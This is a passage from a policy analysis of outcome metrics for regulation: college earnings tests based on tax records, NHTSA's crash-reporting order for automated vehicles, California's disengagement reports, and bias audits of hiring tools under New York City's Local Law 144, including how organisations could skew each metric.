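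The Department of Education has since called earnings figures from college surveys "implausibly high", and blames graduates' faulty memories and bias in who replied. Its 2026 rule gives no figure for the error. One commenter asked the department to use the 2018 surveys to check the accuracy of tax data. It refused, saying that small samples with no control for non-response could not test records that cover everyone, and that the law requires people to report truthfully. The first argument is convincing that the surveys are weak evidence of a programme's median earnings. The legal argument is less convincing for tips, which people often don't report even though the law requires it.

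### Earnings from tax records

Under the 2026 earnings test, the college never handles the earnings data. The procedure has three steps:

1. The department compiles a list of each programme's graduates from its student aid records and from data that the college has reported.
2. After applying the rule's exclusions, it sends the list to the college, which has 60 days to correct it.
3. A federal agency, in practice the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), matches the list to its records and returns one median for the whole group, which the department compares with the benchmark.

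The methods that Corinthian used would be expensive here. A graduate who worked for two days and had no other pay that year would count as working but earning perhaps $200, which would pull the median down. To raise the median, a college would have to arrange real pay in the year that counts. In an example from the U.S. Department of Education's *Program Accountability in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act & Gainful Employment* (2026), an associate degree programme in California faces a benchmark of $36,082. Raising one graduate's pay from $30,000 to that level would cost about $6,000, and a programme well below the benchmark would have to do this for many graduates. Inventing an employer would require filing false wage reports with the tax authorities.

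The list of graduates is easier to influence. The department knows who received federal aid because it paid the money, but it relies on the college to report who finished. A college could falsely report a poorly paid graduate as having withdrawn, though an auditor could catch this by comparing the list with the college's diplomas. A college could also influence the list more subtly through the corrections it seeks during the 60 days. It does not know what each graduate earns at that point, but it may know where some of them work. It therefore has good reason to look for mistakes that would remove a shop assistant from the list, and little reason to look for ones that would remove an engineer.

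Nobody outside government can recalculate the metric, because the college sees the names but not the earnings, and the public sees neither. The department cannot recalculate the median either, because the IRS returns it "in aggregate and not in individual form". This protects graduates' privacy, but anyone except the IRS would struggle to detect a mistake in the matching.

### What a college can appeal

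IHEP says that the new rule limits appeals to calculation errors, which keeps tax data as the only source of earnings figures. ACE lists "a more robust appeals process" for colleges among the changes from the proposal. Both can be true, since the process can be stronger than the one first proposed and still be narrow.

The final text is close to IHEP's reading. The paragraph on appeals opens by limiting them to errors in the department's calculation. A college can dispute which graduates were on the list, which benchmark the department chose, and how it compared the two figures. None of these grounds lets a college replace the IRS median with a survey. The paragraph also allows "such other bases for appeal determined by the Secretary", which a future education secretary might try to use to readmit surveys, but that would be hard to reconcile with the opening limit. Another part of the rule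 requires a hearing official to end a failing programme's loans unless the department's calculation was wrong.

A college has 30 days to file an appeal, and even a narrow one can be useful because the programme keeps its loans while the department considers it. Colleges also see the result before they appeal over the list of graduates, so a failing college will search for names that should not have been there, while a college that passed because of a mistake has no reason to mention it.

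### What tax records leave out

Tax records count only some kinds of income, and only if people report it. The IRS adds up wages and any positive earnings from self-employment, after business expenses. Commenters asked the department to use gross revenue for artists, acupuncturists and other self-employed people. It replied that this would be absurd for a trader who buys goods for $950,000 and sells them for $1 million, since the trader's income is at most $50,000. That is right, but deducting a car or a home office can still make a self-employed graduate look poorer than an employee with the same standard of living. The records also omit barter, some royalties and the housing allowances that many clergy receive.

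Missing income can change a programme's median even if only a few graduates have it. The department overstates its case in thinking that missing income rarely matters because "usually more than half" of a programme's graduates would need to have some before the median changed. In a programme with 31 working graduates, for example, the median is the 16th-lowest recorded salary. If four people recorded below it really earn more than the 20th-lowest salary, the true median is the 20th-lowest. That difference could be enough for a programme just short of its pass mark to pass.

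The comparison group may make this worse, because its earnings come from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau questionnaire in which people state their own income. A barber with only a high school diploma who hides tips from the tax authorities might still report them to the Census Bureau. Those tips would raise the benchmark, while tips that a barbering graduate hid from the tax authorities would be missing from the graduate's measured earnings. The department told critics of the survey that the law requires people to answer it accurately, and that no other census data would meet the statute's requirements. The delay for tipped fields may ease this problem, but it doesn't help self-employed graduates who don't receive tips.

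Graduates who work abroad may be missing from the earnings data. Foreign employers generally don't file US wage reports, so an American employed by a Scottish company would probably have no matched earnings and be left out of the median, as are people who are out of work. This affects few people at most US colleges. It could matter much more for the foreign colleges that take part in federal aid, since the earnings test will apply to them too, using national benchmarks, according to the department's slides.

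Students who received no federal aid are also missing, because the statute bases the test on aid recipients and the department has no comparable records for anyone else. Section 134 of the Higher Education Act bars it from building a federal database that tracks individual students, except for the systems it needs to run student aid. The department also cited this ban when it refused to compare graduates' pay before and after their studies. The ban protects privacy, but it also prevents the government from using its own records to check whether graduates who received aid resemble those who did not.

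Independent records can also cover the wrong people. Some colleges wanted the department to use pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has no stake in any college's result. Those figures cover people who work in an occupation, regardless of how they entered it. A culinary school could then have passed because chefs who trained elsewhere earned enough, even if most of its own graduates did not become chefs.

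### A checklist for an auditable denominator

A rule-maker can use these six tests, which apply to any metric that divides events by a population:

1. **An outside list.** Somebody other than the regulated organisation draws up the list of cases, or each case leaves a trace that the organisation cannot avoid, as a payment of federal aid does.
2. **A closing date.** The list closes before anyone knows the results. If the rule allows later corrections, the regulator looks for errors in both directions, including at organisations that passed.
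3. **Defined exclusions.** The rule names each permitted reason for leaving a case out and the evidence required, and the organisation reports how many cases it excluded for each reason. "Unavailable for employment" needs more support than a name found on the internet.
4. **A worst-case figure.** Next to the main result, the organisation publishes the result with every excluded or missing case counted as a failure. Heald's medical assisting programme would have had to print 57% beside its 100%.
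5. **A search for missing cases.** An auditor who samples only from the organisation's list can find false entries but never omissions. To find those, the auditor starts from another source, such as a diploma register or an exam board's records, and checks whether the same people are on the list.
6. **A right to both halves.** At least one body outside the organisation can legally see the list and the individual results together, and has the staff to recalculate the metric. If privacy law prevents this, as it does for the Education Department, the agency that holds the individual results needs to check the matching itself and publish its error rate.

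## Automated vehicle crash reports and missing mileage

A company that runs self-driving cars usually knows more about their crashes than anyone else, because it owns the cameras and keeps the recordings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has therefore required such companies to report their own crashes since 2021. The current version of its order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

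NHTSA's crash reporting order is probably the most developed outcome rule for AI already in public use, but it sets no limit on crashes. A company that fails to report a crash risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a total of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The crashes themselves can have consequences later, if the reports lead NHTSA to investigate a defect and the company has to recall its cars.

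### Which crashes count

The order binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in it. There were 106 in May 2026, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's notice responding to comments on the order.

It treats two kinds of technology differently. Driver assistance (Level 2 on the industry's scale), such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A prototype intended to reach Level 3 or higher counts as automated driving even with a safety driver on board.

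| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
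| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the information. The vehicle that is towed or whose airbag deploys can be any vehicle in the crash. The company's car doesn't have to hit anything if somebody alleges that it contributed to the crash, for example by braking suddenly.

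Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car. NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold mainly to exclude minor cases in which somebody drives into a stationary car. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a tow. Consumer Reports objected to that change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). A company's count could therefore fall after June 2025 even if its cars crashed just as often, and Waymo (2025) noted this break in its data release notes.

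The company also estimates the damage. When another driver hits an automated car, that estimate can determine whether the crash is reported, because the threshold is $1,000. Expensive sensors make a report more likely. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complains that a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in them.

### The thirty-second rule

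A crash counts if the system was engaged at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Colleges evaded the default rate's window by delaying defaults until after it closed. To evade this one, a company would have to make the system switch off more than 30 seconds before the crash began.

If a driver-assistance system on a 60 mph road drifts towards a barrier and returns control to the driver one second before impact, a human is driving when the car crashes. A rule based only on who was driving at impact would leave the crash out, but the 30-second rule includes it. To avoid the count, the system would have to switch off half a mile before the barrier, when it could rarely detect that a crash was coming. If it could, the driver would have half a minute's warning and could usually avoid the barrier, which would be a real safety improvement. The order also counts attempts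 to engage the system that the car rejected.

The rule still misses crashes that take longer to develop. For example, the system might stop the car in a live traffic lane after the driver falls asleep, then switch off. If a lorry hits the car a minute later, the order requires no report, even though the system chose where to stop. The order also excludes near misses, which NHTSA refused to add because of the extra work for companies.

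The rule also brings in crashes that happened under human control. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the reports on Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within their operating area. It found 977 separate incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. In 107 of them (11%), a human was driving and had not taken over merely to avoid the crash.

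The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, as in the corresponding UN regulation. A five-second window would still cover crashes in which the system switches off just before impact, but it would miss those in which the driver took over ten seconds before impact and had not yet worked out what the car was doing. NHTSA kept the 30 seconds for that reason, citing the time a handover takes and drivers' confusion about who is in control. It also wanted to keep new reports comparable with old ones, though it will reconsider the length of the window when it turns the order into a regulation.

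If companies reported exactly when the automation switched off, analysts could apply either window, which would resolve part of this dispute. IIHS has asked for a similar disclosure, a field showing the level of automation in use immediately before impact.

### A count without miles

NHTSA's standing general order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drove. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that it has not adjusted the crash counts for either.

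Two imaginary fleets each report 20 crashes in a year. Fleet A drove 20 million miles and Fleet B drove 2 million, so B's crash rate is ten times as high. The rates aren't directly comparable, because A drives on freeways and B drives in a city centre, where people crash more often too. Fleet A also carries safety drivers, and a review finds that their interventions prevented another 20 crashes. The figures for human drivers come from the police, so they would be half the true number if people reported only half of their crashes.

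| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 20 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 10 |
| Human crashes per million miles on the same roads, from police reports | 0.8 | 4 |
| Crashes that police would record for humans over the same distance | 16 | 8 |
| Fleet's crashes compared with humans' | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |
| The same, adding the crashes that A's safety drivers prevented | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
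| The same, adding the crashes that humans never reported | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |

The tenfold gap has disappeared, though with other numbers it might have grown, or B might have come out ahead. All of these steps require the mileage, and the later ones also require knowing where the miles were driven and who was in the driver's seat.

IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location for each fleet. NHTSA declined, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies' safety, and that the agency can demand mileage when it investigates a company. This is a fair answer for finding defects, since one clear account of a car failing to detect a pedestrian is alarming however far the fleet has driven. But the order is also the only national source of crash data on these vehicles, so researchers and journalists will use it to compare companies.

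The carmakers' alliance criticises the crash data because they aren't adjusted for miles driven or number of vehicles, but its recommended changes don't include reporting either figure.

### Waymo's figures and an outside check

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo breaks this total down by city. It also lists the NHTSA report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check the crashes against the federal data. They can't check the miles in the same way. The mileage falls short on the checklist for an auditable denominator because nobody outside the company compiles the record of miles driven.

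Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS used Waymo's mileage to test its crash record independently. They first reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, because companies had often reported the same crash several times. They then removed about a quarter of the incidents because a human was driving, the car was not on a public road, or the incident was not really a crash, such as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. That left 736 crashes.

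Next, the researchers read each company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that test. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 89 of these crashes involved Waymo vehicles, including 64 that happened with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas.

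Without this step, Waymo's driverless cars would have looked more dangerous than human drivers. Fewer than one in five of their crashes were serious enough to be counted. Counting all of them would have given roughly 350 crashes, or 7 per million miles, compared with about 4 for humans. A weakness of the method is that it depends on judgement, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash. The researchers say it can't continue as the number of reports grows.

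Waymo controls the mileage figure, but a modest exaggeration could not explain why its reported crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. To hide a rate equal to theirs, the company would have had to claim three times the miles it actually drove.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that during the study period Waymo did not operate without drivers on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The study also excluded freeways from the human figures, so the comparison is fair but applies only to other roads. The newspaper adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty trips weaken the finding that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes more than they weaken the 68% figure.

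Waymo's own comparison is more favourable. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, compared with the 58 its human benchmark predicts). Its method follows a peer-reviewed paper by its researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which matched human drivers to Waymo's cars by vehicle type, road type and location.

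The IIHS and Waymo results are roughly similar in Phoenix, where IIHS found 76% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 71% fewer with injuries and 77% fewer with airbag deployments. They differ widely in San Francisco, where the IIHS figure is 35% and Waymo's are 90% and 84%. The two sources cover different crashes and different years, but the choice of human baseline probably explains part of the gap. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's adjustment is defensible and perhaps better than a plain average, but it shows how much a company can gain from choosing its own baseline.

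Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, NHTSA may receive a report, but the crash won't appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the comparison is consistent, but it would still miss a type of harm that robotaxis might cause more often than people do.

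### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes less about its robotaxis. In July 2026 its head of AI told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The order has no "notable" category, so Tesla decided which incidents to count and which miles to report.

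Even if there were truly no crashes, that would be weak evidence that the automated vehicles were safer than human drivers. At the human rate implied by the IIHS study, about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 1.5 crashes over that distance and would have none about 22% of the time by chance.

Tesla publishes more about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver-assistance system it sells to car owners. These figures describe FSD and an attentive driver working together, and owners can choose to drive difficult stretches themselves. Tesla counts a collision if FSD was active in the five seconds before it, a much shorter window than NHTSA's. It promotes FSD as having one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers.

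Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, disputes that in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The post counts Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the federal data for January to September 2026. There were 536 on highways, up 160% in a year, and 414 on other roads, up 186%. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. This could be partly because Tesla owners now use FSD more in cities, where driving is harder. The share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. But if non-highway miles were twice as risky as highway miles, the shift would have raised the overall crash rate by only about 4%.

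A bigger problem with the comparison is that the crash counts appear to cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, including its older Autopilot system, while the mileage covers only FSD. The order lets companies keep the name of the software version confidential, so an outsider may be unable to tell FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes. These figures don't establish that FSD is less safe than a human driver, but they are a good reason for NHTSA to ask Tesla for mileage covering the same systems as the crash counts.

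### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A robotaxi company learns of a crash almost immediately from the car's sensors, but a carmaker may not, because its customers own the cars and some models record or transmit little crash data. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that some carmakers may report more crashes simply because their cars have better data links.

Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes a year. One learns of 95 because its cars send automatic alerts. The other relies on complaints and lawsuits and learns of 30. In the public data, the first looks about three times as dangerous, even though the second has not lied or broken any rule and only lacks an alert system.

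Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when investigators called. Ford already had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but they did not transmit crash data and were "never intended to serve L2 SGO requirements", meaning those of NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Nothing in this account suggests that Ford designed the programmes to avoid reporting, but the order gave it no reason to make them transmit crash data.

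Consumer Reports wants companies with the technical ability to monitor their cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, not just the car's data link. That doesn't answer the objection, because a company with no information still has nothing to report. But Consumer Reports' requirement would depend on a company's ability to monitor its cars, so some companies will prefer to limit that ability. It would be safer to require every car with driver assistance to send an alert when an airbag deploys and to record whether the system was on.

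The carmakers, by contrast, want to end driver-assistance reports altogether. They argue that the driver is responsible, that NHTSA has other sources, and that the reporting burden keeps growing because roughly half of new cars now offer such systems. NHTSA refused, saying that these reports have contributed to numerous investigations. It expects about 3,700 of them a year from 43 companies. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes for Tesla in nine months, more than a quarter of that annual figure. Tesla's high count may reflect its data links as much as how its cars drive.

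### Redacted narratives

Each report includes a short narrative of what happened. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the narrative.

A case from September 2026 shows what a narrative adds to a report's coded fields. The fields describe a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas that hit a fixed object, with a minor injury and a hospital visit. According to the narrative, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla had withheld its narratives for years. Without this one, a reader would probably imagine a much worse crash. In other cases, the narrative might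 reveal alarming details behind an entry that looks routine.

Redaction also blocks the kind of check that IIHS made of Waymo. The researchers used the narratives to decide which crashes were serious enough to compare with police reports, so they could not make this comparison for a company that withheld every narrative, even if it published perfect mileage data. IIHS has therefore asked NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole narratives, and questions why they may hide even road names, which other federal crash databases include. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

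NHTSA answers that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it has limited confidentiality claims to the three fields. It will keep reviewing what it can release. NHTSA sees the full text, so redaction does not hide a defect from the agency, but it does deprive others of information that could help them notice something NHTSA overlooked.

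NHTSA also rejected proposals for independent verification of the reports, saying it would delay them. The agency checks for missing crashes by reading police reports, news stories and complaints. This works best for conspicuous crashes, and even then a company's report can be misleading. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company had video of it. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA in 2024 and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

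In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, but it plans to write it into permanent regulations, which would reopen the questions of mileage and redaction. The list of planned federal rules published by the Office of Management and Budget includes another on testing automated driving, for which NHTSA will "identify metrics to predict and to track safety outcomes". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also working on requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. A metric that tracks outcomes across fleets would need mileage data, which NHTSA has so far declined to collect.

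### California's disengagement reports

California did collect test mileage, but it paired the mileage with a count of disengagements, which companies could largely define for themselves. Companies testing self-driving cars there had to report both annually, in addition to reporting crashes. State rules defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately.

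Test drivers take over frequently, often as a precaution, and the company decided afterwards which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google, whose project became Waymo, explained in its first report, covering the period up to November 2015, that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year. It reported 341 of these as disengagements.

Suppose two companies each test their cars for 10,000 miles, and each company's drivers take control 50 times. The first reports all 50 takeovers, or one every 200 miles. The second replays each takeover in a simulator and reports only the five in which the car would have hit something, or one every 2,000 miles. The second company may well have followed the definition more closely, but its cars are no better. A company could improve its figure further by testing on emptier roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening,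 which would make the testing more dangerous.

Companies could also keep miles out of the reports by how they classified their technology. Tesla held a California testing permit but reported no autonomous miles in most years because it classed its software as driver assistance. And the reports covered only testing, so a robotaxi service no longer appeared in them once the state had approved it for commercial use.

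In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that would replace the disengagement report with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, alongside mileage. Immobilised vehicles and hard braking would be harder for a company to relabel, because other people can see a robotaxi blocking a junction and a sensor can measure braking. The company would have more discretion over what counts as a system failure. Reporting hard braking also brings back the problem of the pass mark, since a company could tune its cars to brake just below the state's threshold, even when they should brake harder.

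## Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their hiring software. They make this choice at an earlier stage than companies in California, which decided after each takeover whether to report it.

The law took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

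The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the detailed rules. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software puts forward 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.60. The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

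Local Law 144 penalises employers for failing to audit a hiring tool but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can keep using the tool if it publishes the figure. A low ratio can still matter under other laws. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be unlawful and deserves investigation. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 therefore gives potential plaintiffs evidence against it. This creates an informal threshold at 0.8, below which employers have a reason not to publish at all.

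### Whether the law applies

The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and work experience and references 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same. Differences in the score may still determine most outcomes, because a criterion has little effect if nearly every applicant gets the same mark for it, as often happens with references.

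*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that a job seeker could encounter the same software at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one. It recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would remove most of employers' discretion over whether a tool is covered, but it would also require audits of some tools that hardly affect anyone.

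An employer that cuts a tool's weight may be relying on it less, which would not be evasion. The city could test this by checking how often recruiters interview candidates the software ranked low. If they almost never do, the software's rankings determine who gets interviewed, whatever the written weights are.

### Which data the auditor uses

The auditor must normally use historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real candidates. Test data are allowed only if there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and the published summary must explain why historical data were not used and where the test data came from. In the city's examples, an agency with six months of records may use test data, but an employer with three years of sufficient records may not. The rules don't set a minimum number of applicants for historical data to be sufficient.

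The choice of test data can change the result of a bias audit. A tool might score CVs equally when they are in matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. But if women in the real applicant pool have more career breaks than men, a tool that penalises breaks would pass this test and still reject more women.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But employers often use scores to pick a few people from the top. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit's impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16%, or 0.25. This gap can occur without any manipulation by the employer, because the rule sets the audit's cutoff at the median rather than at the score needed to get an interview.

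### Pooled employers

Employers that use the same tool can rely on one audit of their combined data. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records, but a first-time user can rely entirely on other employers' data.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 1.00 |
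| Pooled | 210 of 500 (42%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 0.90 |

Employer A can publish the pooled ratio of 0.90, and readers of the summary cannot tell that its own ratio is 0.60. The same arithmetic applies when a company merges a campus with a high default rate into a bigger one. Pooling also makes the gap look like chance. At employer A, the difference between men and women is 0.20 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 2.9 standard errors, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.96. In the pooled data, it is 1.3 standard errors.

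Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between men and women that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 60% of both its 400 male and its 100 female applicants, and another selects 20% of both its 100 male and its 400 female applicants. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1.00 at each employer, but together they select 52% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.54. An employer that may use either its own data or pooled data can publish whichever result looks better.

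Real records show how much a combined figure can hide. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, scored all of them on how applicants performed in online games. Overall, its software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8.

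The researchers then examined each position separately, following federal guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both criteria. Correcting for the false positives expected from hundreds of tests lowered the figure to 10.6%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

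In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explained the pattern with the example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that "the averages would look balanced". The data predate Local Law 144, so they are not evidence of employers' motives under it. They show that a vendor could accurately report passing overall ratios while some of its positions failed the federal test. The city's rules require a breakdown by race and sex but not by job.

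### Small groups and unknown applicants

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is reasonable because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In a worked example in the city's rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, the lowest in the table. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

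However, the limit is a share of the data, not a number of people. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to measure the group's selection rate to within about two percentage points. A limit based on group size, which a later chapter examines, would fit the statistical problem better. The audits in *Null Compliance* omitted 20% of impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The auditor must still publish an omitted group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

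Readers cannot do the same for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The summary must give the number of these applicants but need not state how many the tool selected. Suppose it selects 50 of 100 known men, 45 of 100 known women and 30 of 100 people whose sex is unknown. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If all the unknown applicants were women, it would be 0.75, but readers cannot calculate this figure without knowing that the tool selected 30 of them.

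Race was unknown for about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data, partly because each employer decided whether the vendor could ask. An employer that never asks also has little historical data it can use in an audit, so it may be allowed to use test data instead.

### Why a missing report proved nothing

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

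These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. An employer without a report might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might also have been unaware of the law, still been looking for an auditor, posted the report where the students could not find it, or kept its audit private. Notices could also be missing because employers may send them to candidates by post or email. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot confirm that one has not.

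The contents of the reports are more suspicious than their scarcity. Of 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Suppose 100 employers each had a tool audited, and 50 of the tools had a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with clean audits published but only one of the others did, the public would see 51 reports, 50 of them clean. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

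### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

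Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The figure counts potential violations, not guilty companies. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review could show that the city missed faults in published reports, but not how many employers had wrongly published nothing.

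The department relied mainly on complaints, which is a weak method because applicants seldom know what software has scored them. The method was weaker still because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. In one call, a tester posing as a victim was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. Its belief that non-compliance is rare rests largely on a complaint system that did not work. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate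 all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

*Null Compliance* says that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

The agency has become more assertive since then. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine. Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became commissioner early in the year. The alert advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

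Most of the initiatives WilmerHale describes, however, concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and no news outlet seems to have reported a penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026. Illinois has taken a more direct approach, with amendments in force since 1 January that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### Evasion, confusion and cost

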